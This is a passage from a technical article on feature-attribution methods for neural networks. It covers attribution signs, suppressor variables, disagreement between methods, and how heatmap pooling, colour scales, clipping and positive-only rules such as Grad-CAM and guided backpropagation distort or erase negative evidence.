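For the earlier example of f(x) = 3x − x², with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, the average slope over the covered part of the line is 2σ − 1. The average is −0.5 over a quarter of the line, 0 over half of it and +1 over the whole line. As Mehrpanah and colleagues note, an average that changes continuously from negative to positive must pass through zero. They conclude that the sign of an attribution does not necessarily reflect whether the contribution to the prediction is negative or positive.

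This conclusion is too pessimistic for standard integrated gradients. The method always integrates along the whole line from the baseline to the input, and completeness constrains the signs of the attributions by requiring them to add up to the change in score. Stopping halfway amounts to using a different baseline, x = 1, where the score is also 2, so an attribution of zero is correct for that baseline.

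The result is more troubling for methods such as SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added. The user has to choose the noise level without a baseline. Adding up results from several noise levels can also make values with opposite signs cancel, which is one reason Mehrpanah and colleagues give for squaring gradients first.

### Features that cancel noise

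A feature can have a large negative weight even if it provides no evidence about the class on its own. Suppose a classifier has to tell whether a lamp is on (z = +1) or off (z = −1) from two light sensors. The first sensor measures the lamp plus daylight, and the second measures only daylight. With η for the amount of daylight above or below average, the readings are

x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η

The second reading, x₂, is useless by itself because daylight does not depend on the lamp. The first, x₁, is useful but unreliable because a bright day can look like a lit lamp. Subtracting the second from the first gives the exact answer, x₁ − x₂ = z, so the best weights are +1 and −1. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it helps a model by removing noise from another feature.

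Daylight does not make a lit lamp less likely, though the weight of −1 could easily be read that way. The contributions are no easier to interpret. With the lamp on and η = 0.5, the readings contribute +1.5 and −0.5. With the lamp also on but η = −0.5, they contribute +0.5 and +0.5. The second sensor's contribution counts against the lamp being on when the day is bright and for it when the day is dull, whether the lamp is on or off.

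*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) raised this problem for models that predict mental states from brain recordings. It gives the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a cognitive function originates to decide where to remove brain tissue. A large weight could lead the surgeon to a place whose signal only helps the model subtract noise.

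Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a more general version of this example, in which both features contain noise. If the noise has a correlation of c between the features and standard deviations of s₁ and s₂, the best weights satisfy

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

The sign of the suppressor's weight therefore depends only on how the noise in the two features is related, not on the class. The weight is negative if the noise in both features tends to move in the same direction, and positive if it tends to move in opposite directions.

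Most of the methods that Wilming and colleagues studied, including the gradient and permutation importance, gave the suppressor some importance. Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the predictions become. It has no direction but still gives the suppressor importance, so removing signs does not solve the problem. One exception was a method from Haufe and colleagues that replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. For the second light sensor, this covariance is zero because the output equals z and daylight is unrelated to z.

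Whether the other methods are wrong depends on what one wants to explain. Wilming and colleagues call a feature important only if it has a statistical association with the class, so by their definition any attribution to a suppressor is an error. But the classifier uses the second sensor and would make more mistakes without it, so an explanation of the classifier that left it out would be incomplete. The negative weight correctly describes the model's calculation, but it is a mistake to read it as a fact about lamps and daylight. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that manipulating a suppressor can change a model's prediction without affecting the real outcome. For example, covering the second sensor would change the classifier's output without turning on the lamp.

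A suppressor's Shapley value can be positive or negative, depending on how the definition handles missing features. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two common definitions. The marginal definition fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, while the conditional definition averages only over values that are plausible given the known features. The two definitions agree in general only if the features are independent.

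In the lamp example, suppose the readings are 1.5 and 0.5 and η follows a standard normal distribution. The marginal definition gives the second sensor −0.5, the same as its contribution in the linear model, while the conditional definition gives it about +0.05. A first reading of 1.5 alone makes it likely that the lamp is on, with an expected score of about 0.91, and the second reading makes it certain. Under the conditional definition, the second sensor always supports the correct answer because it helps to interpret the first.

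### How often methods disagree about the sign

Practitioners care whether an attribution is positive or negative. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation methods. Of the 25, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction, and 19 counted opposite signs on an important feature as a disagreement. One described a loan denial for which one explanation showed bankruptcy as a positive contribution and another as a negative one. This person would trust the prediction given the first explanation but not the second.

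Krishna and colleagues defined sign agreement to measure such conflicts. It compares the k features with the largest absolute attributions in each of two explanations and gives the fraction of k that appear in both lists with the same sign. A low value can mean either that the signs differ or that the lists contain different features.

On photographs divided into regions, LIME and KernelSHAP, a sampling method that approximates Shapley values, had a sign agreement of 0.92. Their lists shared 95% of their regions, which suggests that about 97% of the shared regions had the same sign. Agreement was much worse on news articles, where Krishna and colleagues measured how often two methods gave the same sign and rank to a word in the top 11. The result was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. But agreement on rank alone was also below 0.1 in most cases, so opposite signs can explain little of the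 disagreement.

In tests on data about criminal defendants, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but agreement between the two pairs was poor. This is expected, because the first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution.

*XALIGN* (2026) later confirmed that methods can disagree about direction. It compared LIME with two ways of calculating SHAP values on weather and credit data, and the three did not always give the same direction to the same range of a feature's values. It suggests that such conflicts may arise where features interact, data are scarce or the model's decision boundary is curved.

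Other recent measurements concern the order of features instead of their signs. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME's top feature ranked only eleventh under SHAP. Two explanations can share most of their top features and still differ on both order and sign, so a high overlap is weak evidence that they agree.

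Signs can also differ between two equally good models, even with the same explanation method. Suppose two features are almost always equal, such as two measurements of a person's height. The models 2x₁ − x₂ and 2x₂ − x₁ then make nearly the same predictions, so the data cannot show which is better. But if both features equal 1 and the baseline is zero, their contributions are +2 and −1 in the first model and −1 and +2 in the second. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found opposite signs for the same feature in models of nearly identical accuracy, with no way to predict when this would happen.

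Correlated features are common. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) surveyed 77 public datasets and found that 92% had at least one pair of features with a correlation stronger than 0.5. In 68% of the datasets, the ranking of features was unstable, with more than 10% of comparisons reversing between models. The study used average absolute SHAP values, so it could not detect changes of sign. It notes that benchmark datasets may be less stable than data from which engineers have removed correlated features.

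### From the sign to the model's behaviour

People often use a positive attribution to predict what would happen if a feature increased. For example, a rejected loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a broad class of attribution methods cannot reliably answer such questions.

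The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem also requires a baseline that extends outside the small region around the input that the user cares about, and a set of possible models that includes simple piecewise linear functions. Sets of ReLU neural networks usually include such functions.

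Two models with a single feature x illustrate the reason for the result. Their scores, 3x − x² and x, both equal 0 at a baseline of x = 0 and 2 at an input of x = 2, so any complete method must give the feature an attribution of +2 in both models. But increasing x further lowers the first score and raises the second, so the attribution does not indicate whether an increase in the feature will raise or lower the score.

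Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for every attribution value and every pair of behaviours near the input. One can keep a model's behaviour near the input fixed and adjust its behaviour further away to produce any desired attribution. If a user applies a rule to the attribution to decide whether a model is increasing or decreasing, the rule's chances of correctly recognising an increasing model and a decreasing one add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than tossing a coin.

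A worst-case result doesn't show how often the sign is misleading in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied an average case. They used models of the form axⁿ − x, with an input of 1 and a random value of a from a standard normal distribution. They state that the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of these models if the average of xⁿ over the baseline values is between 1/2 and 1.

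For example, if n is 2 and the baseline is equally likely to be −0.87 or +0.87, the signs differ whenever a is between 0.5 and about 4, which happens 31% of the time. However, the stated range requires a further condition, such as baseline values that average zero. If +0.87 were the only baseline value, the signs would differ in only about 1% of models, because the baseline would be so close to the input that the average slope between them would nearly equal the slope at the input.

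Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They varied each feature's value by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded whether higher or lower values gave a higher average output. They then tried to predict this result from the feature's attribution. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

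The signs can still be correct as contributions, but the loan applicant is asking what would happen if the input changed. The gradient answers this for very small changes, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it is reliable for detecting whether a model responds to them. The problem disappears in a linear model because the slope is the same everywhere, but the user still has to take the baseline into account. For example, the pixel with a value of 0.2 has a contribution of −0.8 against a white baseline, yet making it brighter raises the score.

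For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model responds to a group of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. They assume a limit on how quickly the model's output can change. Answering the loan applicant's question takes far fewer runs, one for each of a few higher incomes.

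## What is lost between the computed numbers and the picture?

An image classifier receives three values for each pixel of a colour photograph, one each for red, green and blue, and most pixel-level attribution methods calculate a number for each value. A heatmap shows only one colour per pixel, so software has to combine the three numbers and fit the results to a colour scale, and it often cuts off the extremes. Any of these steps can hide a correctly calculated positive or negative sign, and some can make it look reversed.

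### Combining colour channels

Suppose a pixel's red, green and blue channels have attributions of +3, −3 and +1. Combining them into one number is called pooling, and there are several ways to do it. The table compares this pixel (A) with two others:

| Pooling rule | A: +3, −3, +1 | B: +1, 0, 0 | C: −3, +3, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Sum of positive values | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum of absolute values | 7 | 1 | 7 |
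| Largest absolute value | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Euclidean norm | 4.4 | 1 | 4.4 |

(The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squares.)

Only the plain sum preserves completeness, so the pixel values still add up to the change in score. But it gives A and B the same value, although A's channels have much larger effects. This can happen when a network detects red by subtracting the green channel from the red one. In a yellow pixel, both channels are strong, so their contributions nearly cancel. The sum correctly shows that the pixel as a whole contributed little, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses the pixel's colour.

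The last three rules distinguish A from B but give A and C the same value, although A supports the class and C opposes it. The sum of positive values gives C a 3, so a pixel that counts against the class overall would appear to support it fairly strongly.

The order of operations also affects the values in a map. In a positive-only map, A has a value of 4 if the software discards negative values before adding the channels, but 1 if it adds the channels first. Captum adds the channels first, so A gets 1 in its positive-only and absolute maps and 0 in its negative-only map. The example code in *Visualizing Results*, the plotting guide for the attribution library Zennit, takes absolute values first, which would give A a value of 7. Two maps of the same attributions, both described as absolute, can thus differ sevenfold at one pixel. In their checklist, Sarpong and Commey therefore also ask authors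 to report any aggregation, normalisation, clipping or recolouring applied before display. Pooling can also affect how explanation methods score in benchmarks.

Text classifiers have the same problem, because a network represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the gradient has one value for each number. Multiplying each number by its gradient value and adding the products (a dot product) gives the word's gradient times input, which can be positive or negative. The norm of the gradient gives only a size, without a sign.

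If a word's embedding is (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.5, 3), the dot product is 1 − 3 = −2 and the norm of the gradient is about 3.04. If both gradient values changed sign, the dot product would become +2 but the norm would stay the same. A map of norms could therefore shade "superb" and "dull" identically. However, large positive and negative products within one word can cancel in the dot product, as values can in the pixel sum.

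### Averaging over many inputs

People often average attributions over a dataset to see which features a classifier relies on overall. Averaging a feature's SHAP values keeps the direction of its effect, but positive and negative values from different inputs can cancel. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this but loses the direction.

The lamp classifier from the previous section, which subtracts its second sensor's reading (daylight) from its first sensor's (lamp plus daylight), shows the difference. Suppose that the lamp is on half the time, that daylight follows a standard normal distribution, and that the SHAP values use the marginal definition. The means are then:

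| | First sensor | Second sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Mean SHAP value, all inputs | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value, all inputs | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| Mean SHAP value, lamp on | +1 | 0 |

The zeros in the first row follow from completeness and don't show that the classifier ignores both sensors. Completeness means that the SHAP values for each input add up to its score minus the average score. Their means over the data that define this average must therefore add up to zero across all features. In a linear model, each feature's mean is also zero separately.

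The absolute means show that the classifier uses both sensors, but not how. Averaging the signed values separately for each class is more informative. When the lamp is on, the first sensor raises the score for the correct answer by 1 on average, while the second raises it on some days and lowers it on others.

A mean absolute value also doesn't show how an effect is distributed across decisions. A value of 0.1 could come from a feature that contributes 0.1 to every decision or from one that contributes 10 to one decision in a hundred. Plots with signed bars may still order features by absolute value, which is the default for bar plots according to Tessl's *Visualization and Plotting*, a reference to SHAP's plotting functions.

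### Matching colours to signs

A sequential colour scale runs from pale to intense and suits values without signs. A diverging scale has two colours that meet at a neutral one, such as blue and red meeting at white. It shows signs correctly only if the neutral colour stands for zero.

Zennit's guide shows two ways to apply its default blue-white-red scale to a test image whose values run from −0.5 to +1. The symmetric option runs the scale from −1 to +1, so zero is white. The default option stretches the scale from the lowest value to the highest, which puts white at the midpoint, +0.25. Zero and every positive value below 0.25 then look pale blue. The guide warns that this makes the attributions appear mostly negative, and it recommends the symmetric option for signed data.

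The error can be worse when all the values have the same sign. Without "dull", the film review from the first section has contributions of +2.0 for "superb", +1.0 for "moving" and +0.3 for "but". Stretching the color scale from 0.3 to 2.0 puts white at the midpoint, 1.15. "But" becomes fully blue and "moving" slightly blue, so two of the three supporting words look like opposing evidence. Absolute values have the same problem on a stretched diverging scale, because the smallest ones turn blue.

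Scaling positive and negative values separately causes a different distortion, because it hides their relative size. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) colours positive values green and negative values red, and scales the two separately. A strongest positive value of 10 and a strongest negative value of −0.1 would both appear at full brightness. Captum uses a shared scale for its signed map but separate scales for its positive-only and negative-only maps, so brightness is not comparable between those two maps.

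Two contrasting colours do not always represent the signs of attributions. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) use a blue-grey-red scale in *SmoothGrad* to compare explanations of two classes for the same image, such as cat and dog. They rescale each class's map to run from 0 to 1 and subtract the second from the first. A blue pixel has a higher rescaled value for the second class, but it does not necessarily count against the first.

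### Clipping extreme values

A few pixels usually have far larger attributions than the rest. If the largest value sets the scale, most of the others become too faint to see. Smilkov and colleagues found that maps could be almost entirely black unless they capped the extreme values, and that capping at the 99th percentile was enough.

Sundararajan and colleagues measured how much attribution a map can hide. They used integrated gradients with a black baseline to explain why the image network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "fireboat". A simple map of the positive attributions highlighted the water jets on the left but missed those on the right and the structure of the boat. It looked much like a map of only the 500 pixels with the largest attributions, which held 7.7% of the total attribution magnitude. Across 63 images and three attribution methods, covering 80% of the magnitude took about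 150,000 pixels out of a million.

Much of the positive attribution disappeared because the brightness scale was set by the largest value. When the positive pixels were ranked from largest to smallest, the largest attribution was about 25 times that of the pixel at which the running total reached 75%. On a screen with brightness levels from 0 to 255, that pixel would have a level of about 10, which looks black. Clipping all values above the 99th percentile reduced the ratio to 5 and raised the pixel's level to about 50, which is visible, but it also made the top 1% of pixels all look equally strong.

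Clipping can also change which side appears to dominate a signed map. Suppose one pixel has an attribution of +100 and fifty pixels have −1 each. The net value is +50, in favour of the class. If the software clips magnitudes at 1, the map shows one green pixel and fifty equally intense red ones. A reader could easily conclude that the evidence was mostly against the class.

"Clipping the top 2%" can refer to 2% of the pixels or 2% of the total attribution. Clipping at the 98th percentile affects 20,000 pixels in a million. Captum's default setting of 2 clips the highest-valued pixels that together hold 2% of the total attribution, which are usually far fewer. In the fireboat map, where the top 500 pixels held 7.7% of the total, this setting would clip at most about 130 pixels.

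### What ophthalmologists preferred

Sundararajan and colleagues tested two of these display choices with five ophthalmologists. The doctors graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. For each photograph, they then saw two maps of the same attributions side by side, in random order, and chose the one that better supported their assessment. Two doctors assessed each photograph.

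The first comparison, on 87 images, was between an unclipped map and one that capped values above the 95th percentile and set those below the 30th to zero. The doctors preferred the unclipped map by about two to one. They faulted the unclipped map more often for missing important features, and the clipped map more often for highlighting irrelevant ones. Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that they had probably clipped too aggressively, and suggest giving users a slider.

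The second comparison, on 51 images, was between the clipped map and outlines of the most important regions. To draw the outlines, the software marked every pixel with a nonzero attribution, grouped neighbouring pixels into regions, ranked the regions by total attribution and traced the borders of the top ones. The doctors preferred the outlines by about two to one, although these missed features more often. In 31 of the 36 assessments in which a doctor did not prefer the outlines, the doctor cited a missed feature.

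The test varied clipping and outlines but not sign, so it provides no evidence for or against showing negative attributions. Other experiments have compared signed with unsigned displays. The test also measured which map the doctors preferred, not whether the maps improved their diagnoses. A doctor may call a feature irrelevant even though the classifier relies on it. In one image, the map highlighted a notch at the edge of the photograph. The notch is not a sign of disease, but Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the network may have linked certain cameras with certain cases. A display that hid the notch might have pleased the doctors more while concealing a fault in the model.

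### Two kinds of negative pixel

Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that negative pixels arise in two ways. Some lie next to positive pixels within the same feature, probably because the network detects edges and the two signs fall on opposite sides of an edge. Occasionally, a whole feature is negative and counts against the predicted class.

A pixel can receive a negative attribution even when it belongs to a feature that supports the class. Suppose a simple edge detector subtracts the brightness of the right pixel from that of the left. With a black baseline, a left pixel of 0.9 contributes +0.9 and a right pixel of 0.2 contributes −0.2, so the edge as a whole supports the class by 0.7. The right pixel is shown in red only because the edge would have been stronger if that pixel had been completely black, not because the network found an object that counts against the class.

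In the fireboat photograph, the negative pixels always appeared alongside positive ones. Showing such pixels adds clutter and little information, but hiding negative pixels that form a whole opposing feature removes part of the explanation. It is hard to know in advance which kind an image contains, so Sundararajan and colleagues recommend showing experts both signs at first and hiding the negative values only if they prove mostly redundant.

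This advice is sensible, but it rests on their observations of example maps. They did not count how often each kind occurs, and the proportions could change with a different classifier or explained score. They explained the softmax probability of "fireboat", and a whole feature can have a negative attribution for that score merely because it raises another class's logit more.

Summing the signed attributions within each region could help distinguish an edge like the one above from a feature that counts against the class. The two sides of the edge sum to +0.7, whereas the feature has a negative total. Summing absolute values would make both look important without showing this difference.

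### What software shows by default

Few widely used image displays follow the advice to show both signs first:

| Software | Default image display | How it treats opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Captum | Absolute map | Shows it in the same colour as supporting evidence |
| Seldon's Alibi Explain | Absolute map | Shows it in the same colour as supporting evidence |
| LIME (Python) | Up to five supporting regions | Hides it |
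| LIME (R) | Supporting regions | Hides it |
| SHAP | Signed map | Shows it in blue |
| Zennit | Blue-white-red map, stretched from minimum to maximum | Shows it, but zero may not be white |

The Python version of LIME divides an image into regions and by default selects the five with the largest positive weights. It marks them all in the same way, so a region with a weight of 0.03 looks as important as one with a weight of 0.30. To see only regions with negative weights, a user must turn one setting on and another off, because the software returns an error if both are on. The R version has a single setting for showing regions with negative weights, which is off by default according to lime's *Display image explanations as superpixel areas*.

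Showing both signs in the Python version also changes which supporting regions appear. Suppose the regions have weights of +0.30, −0.25, −0.20, +0.10, −0.08, +0.05, +0.04 and +0.03. The default display shows all five positive regions. The two-sided display shows the five regions with the largest absolute weights, so three opposing regions replace three of the supporting ones. A user who compared the two pictures might think the explanation itself had changed.

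The two-sided display then colours supporting regions green and opposing ones red, regardless of the size of their weights. VisuaLIME is a separate implementation of the method, which its developers wrote partly to gain more control over the display. They call the green and red colouring "somewhat misleading" because its strength depends on the colours in the original photograph.

For text and tables, LIME shows both signs by default. With two classes, it gives each class a colour instead of labelling words positive or negative. In one example, blue words indicate "atheism" and orange words "Christian", which makes it harder to mistake which class a word supports. However, LIME's bar chart prints the size of each weight without a minus sign, so readers must tell the direction from the bar's colour and position.

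Captum's text display is also always signed, in the same green and red as its signed image map, but it clips values to the range −1 to 1. Unless the user rescales the film review's contributions first, "superb" at +2.0 and "moving" at +1.0 get the same green. The strongest red is also slightly paler than the strongest green, so opposing words look a little weaker than supporting words with attributions of the same size. For images, Captum leaves out the colour bar by default, and two of its display styles cannot show both signs because they have no way to represent a negative value. One multiplies the photograph by the attributions, and the other uses them to set each pixel's transparency.

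SHAP's image plot, like its text display, uses red for what raises the model's output and blue for what lowers it. That output may be a logit rather than a probability, and a pixel that raises a class's logit can still lower its probability, as the ears did in the cat and lynx example. The tutorial *Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification* by cgarbin says that red pixels raise the probability of a class, but the SHAP documentation it quotes refers only to the model's output.

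## What does a map of positive contributions alone leave out?

Software can produce a positive-only map by calculating all the attributions and then hiding the negative ones, which leaves the positive values unchanged. A method can also discard negative values during the calculation, but this changes the positive values too, because later steps no longer include the negative values to offset them.

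Suppose a pixel affects a score along two routes through a network, which contribute +5 and −4, so its attribution is +1. Hiding negative values in the finished map leaves it at +1, but discarding negative contributions during the calculation raises it to +5. If the routes instead contribute +4 and −5, the attribution is −1. Hiding negative values then shows zero, but discarding them during the calculation gives +4, so a pixel that lowers the score overall appears to support the class.

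### Hiding negative values at the end

LIME's default image display shows up to five supporting regions and hides the others without changing any weights. The reader cannot tell whether a blank region lowered the score, had no effect, or supported the class too weakly to reach the top five.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, built the same choice into a formula. Their method explains convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, each recording where one pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives feature map Aₖ a weight by averaging the gradient of the class's logit, y, over the grid's Z positions. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative results to zero:

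αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because they wanted only the features with a positive influence on the class. They argue that negative locations probably belong to other categories in the image. They tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by drawing a box around the largest highlighted area and comparing it with the object's true position. The localisation error was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it.

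Part of this gap may come from rescaling. The boxes enclosed values above 15% of the map's maximum, a threshold that excludes negative values even without a ReLU. But if software first rescales a map from the range −1 to +1 to the range 0 to 1, zero becomes 0.5 and every original value above −0.7 passes the threshold, so the box can include regions that count against the class.

A positive-only Grad-CAM map works well for showing which parts of the photograph raised the score for "dog". It needs only one colour and usually marks the dog. Hiding negative values can also reduce clutter in pixel-level maps, where many negative pixels just line the edges of supporting features. But the map cannot show whether a cat elsewhere in the photograph nearly changed the decision, and it is blank if every location lowers the score.

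The map depends on where the ReLU is applied. Suppose an image shows a cat and a dog. One feature map detects fur and has a weight of +2 for "cat", while another detects dogs' snouts and has a weight of −3. At the cat's location, the fur value is 1 and the snout value is 0. At the dog's location, they are 0.5 and 1.

| Calculation | Cat's location | Dog's location |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | +2 | −2 |
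| ReLU after the sum (Grad-CAM) | 2 | 0 |
| ReLU on the weights before the sum | 2 | 1 |
| Absolute weights before the sum | 2 | 4 |

Applying a ReLU to the weights makes the dog appear to support "cat" a little, while taking their absolute values makes it appear to be the main reason for the label. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) notes that several successors to Grad-CAM apply the ReLU to gradients or other components, and argues that it belongs after the sum. If a location's heatmap value is its Shapley value, we can tell whether the location contributed positively only from the finished sum.

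### Blocking negative gradients on the way back

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation discard negative values much earlier. Both start from the explained score and work back towards the pixels, as an ordinary gradient calculation does, but they change what happens at each ReLU. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, set out the differences:

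| Method | When a gradient passes back through a ReLU |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | The unit's input is positive |
| Deconvolution | The arriving gradient is positive |
| Guided backpropagation | Both are positive |

According to *Guided AbsoluteGrad* (Huang and Liu, 2024), the argument for guided backpropagation is that negative gradients come from neurons deactivated for the target class. The method produces much cleaner images than ordinary gradient maps. But negative gradients can also carry information needed for the calculation.

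For example, suppose a network calculates y = 3 ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(x), with a separate unit for each term. The output is 0 for every x, so the true gradient is 0. At x = 1, both units are active and receive gradients of +3 and −3. An ordinary gradient calculation adds the two and gets 0. Guided backpropagation blocks the −3 and gives 3, which wrongly suggests that the output depends on x. Deconvolution also gives 3, even at x = −1, where neither unit is active.

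Explaining the opposite score, −y, also gives 3. The two branches swap signs, so guided backpropagation now blocks the branch it let through before. An input with no effect therefore appears to support both a class and its opposite.

Blocking can also remove a real influence. If y = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) and both inputs are 1, the gradients are +1 and −1, but guided backpropagation gives 1 and 0. The map may still contain negative values, because the backward pass applies the first layer's weights after the last ReLU. A negative value means that brightening the pixel would weaken a supporting pattern along the paths the method kept, not that the pixel is evidence against the class.

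### The z-plus and alpha-beta rules

The alpha-beta rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, which treats a neuron's upward and downward pushes separately, can also discard negative values. In full, the rule is:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α × zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β × zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what input i adds to neuron j, the plus and minus signs mark its positive and negative parts, and α − β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z-plus rule, which ignores inputs that lower the total. Deep Taylor decomposition uses this rule in layers whose inputs cannot be negative, such as those after a ReLU.

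The film-review classifier from the first section shows how these rules differ from hiding:

| Word | Contribution | Negatives hidden | z-plus | α = 2, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | +2.0 | +2.0 | +0.48 | +0.97 |
| moving | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.24 | +0.48 |
| but | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.07 | +0.15 |
| dull | −2.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Total | +0.8 | +3.3 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

The z-plus values add up to the logit only because the rule shrinks the values of the supporting words to offset "dull", so the correct total does not make them a complete account of the logit. Without "dull" in the review, the attribution of "superb" would rise from 0.48 to 2.0, even though "superb" would have the same effect on the logit.

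With α = 2 and β = 1, the alpha-beta rule restores "dull" to the map but gives it the wrong magnitude, because the rule fixes the ratio of opposing to supporting relevance. If "dull" contributed only −0.5, the logit would be 2.8 and the rule would give "dull" −2.8, so weaker criticism would get a larger negative attribution.

The z-plus rule can still produce negative values. The logit for "unfavourable" is −0.8, and "dull" is the only word that supports that class. The rule therefore assigns the whole −0.8 to "dull".

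Ancona and colleagues left deep Taylor decomposition out of their comparison of methods because it assumes that the input contains no negative evidence. They report that this assumption did not hold for their image and text classification tasks. It clearly fails for any review that contains both praise and criticism.

### Recovering the photograph instead of the reason

Guided backpropagation became popular because it produces recognisable pictures. Nie and colleagues showed that the pictures can be recognisable for reasons unrelated to the decision. They analysed a small convolutional network with random weights, which has learned nothing. They proved that if the network has enough filters (the pattern detectors of a convolutional layer), guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class it explains.

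For example, suppose a two-pixel image has values (1, 0), and a network has two filters with weights (1, 1) and two with weights (1, −1). All four filters output 1. One filter of each pair raises the class score by its output and the other lowers it by the same amount, so the true gradient is (0, 0). Guided backpropagation keeps only the two filters that raise the score, and their weights add up to (2, 0), a brighter copy of the image. For a class where each filter has the opposite effect, it keeps the other two and gets (2, 0) again.

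With random weights, the ordinary gradient gives noise. Deconvolution does too, unless the network has max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small area. In that case, deconvolution also recovers much of the image. In trained networks, early filters respond mostly to edges, so the methods recover outlines and lose much of the background. This can make it look as though the method had picked out the important object.

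Nie and colleagues then tested VGG-16, a trained image network, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they used each method to make maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the two maps. The distance was much larger for the gradient method than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a fur hat. This changed the gradient map greatly but hardly changed the other two.

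### Converging on one map for every class

The z-plus rule loses information about the class in a different way. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) point out that the rule multiplies relevance at every layer by a matrix with no negative entries. They prove that, under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix. Multiplying any starting values by a rank-1 matrix gives the same pattern, differing only in scale and sign.

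Suppose each layer has two neurons, A and B. A passes 70% of its relevance to A in the layer below and 30% to B, while B passes 40% to A and 60% to B. The explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance at A, and that of "dog" starts with all of it at B. After one layer, A holds 70% of the relevance for "cat" and 40% for "dog". After two layers, the figures are 61% and 52%, and after five they are 57.2% and 57.0%, so the two explanations are practically the same.

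Sixt and colleagues checked this on 200 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, another image network. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. The methods that converge scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The alpha-beta rule also converged with α = 2 and β = 1, so restoring a fixed share of negative relevance did not prevent convergence. Much larger values of α and β did, but they produced noisy maps.

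DeepLIFT avoided the problem, although it too separates positive from negative contributions. Its rule for linear layers lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged as well, which is good evidence that the interaction preserves information about the class.

They suggest that few people noticed the problem because popular image collections usually show one object per picture, so a map that always marks the most prominent object looks correct. Such a map may even be adequate for some purposes. They give the example of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local features predict the disease and the images contain little conflicting evidence.

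In *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) compared saliency methods with variants that treat the signs differently. They used VGG-16 and the PASCAL VOC photographs, many of which contain several kinds of object. They measured the correlation between the maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes. A high correlation means that the map hardly depends on the class.

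They also measured accuracy as how often a map's highest point fell inside the object it was meant to explain. Then they reused the top class's map for every object in the photograph. Accuracy should fall if maps differ between classes.

| Method | Correlation between classes | Accuracy, each class's own map | Accuracy, top class's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM, absolute values before the sum | 0.69 | 60.4% | 58.1% |
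| Gradient | 0.44 | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Relevance propagation, both signs | 0.59 | 51.1% | 44.2% |
| Relevance propagation, z-plus | 0.99 | 50.6% | 50.0% |

Ordinary Grad-CAM also produces a positive-only map, yet its maps depended on the class more than any others in the table. Grad-CAM hides negative values only after the sum, so the other maps' insensitivity to the class came from removing signs before it. Keeping both signs did not fully solve the problem, as Khakzar and colleagues note that gradient maps for different classes still looked alike in many images.

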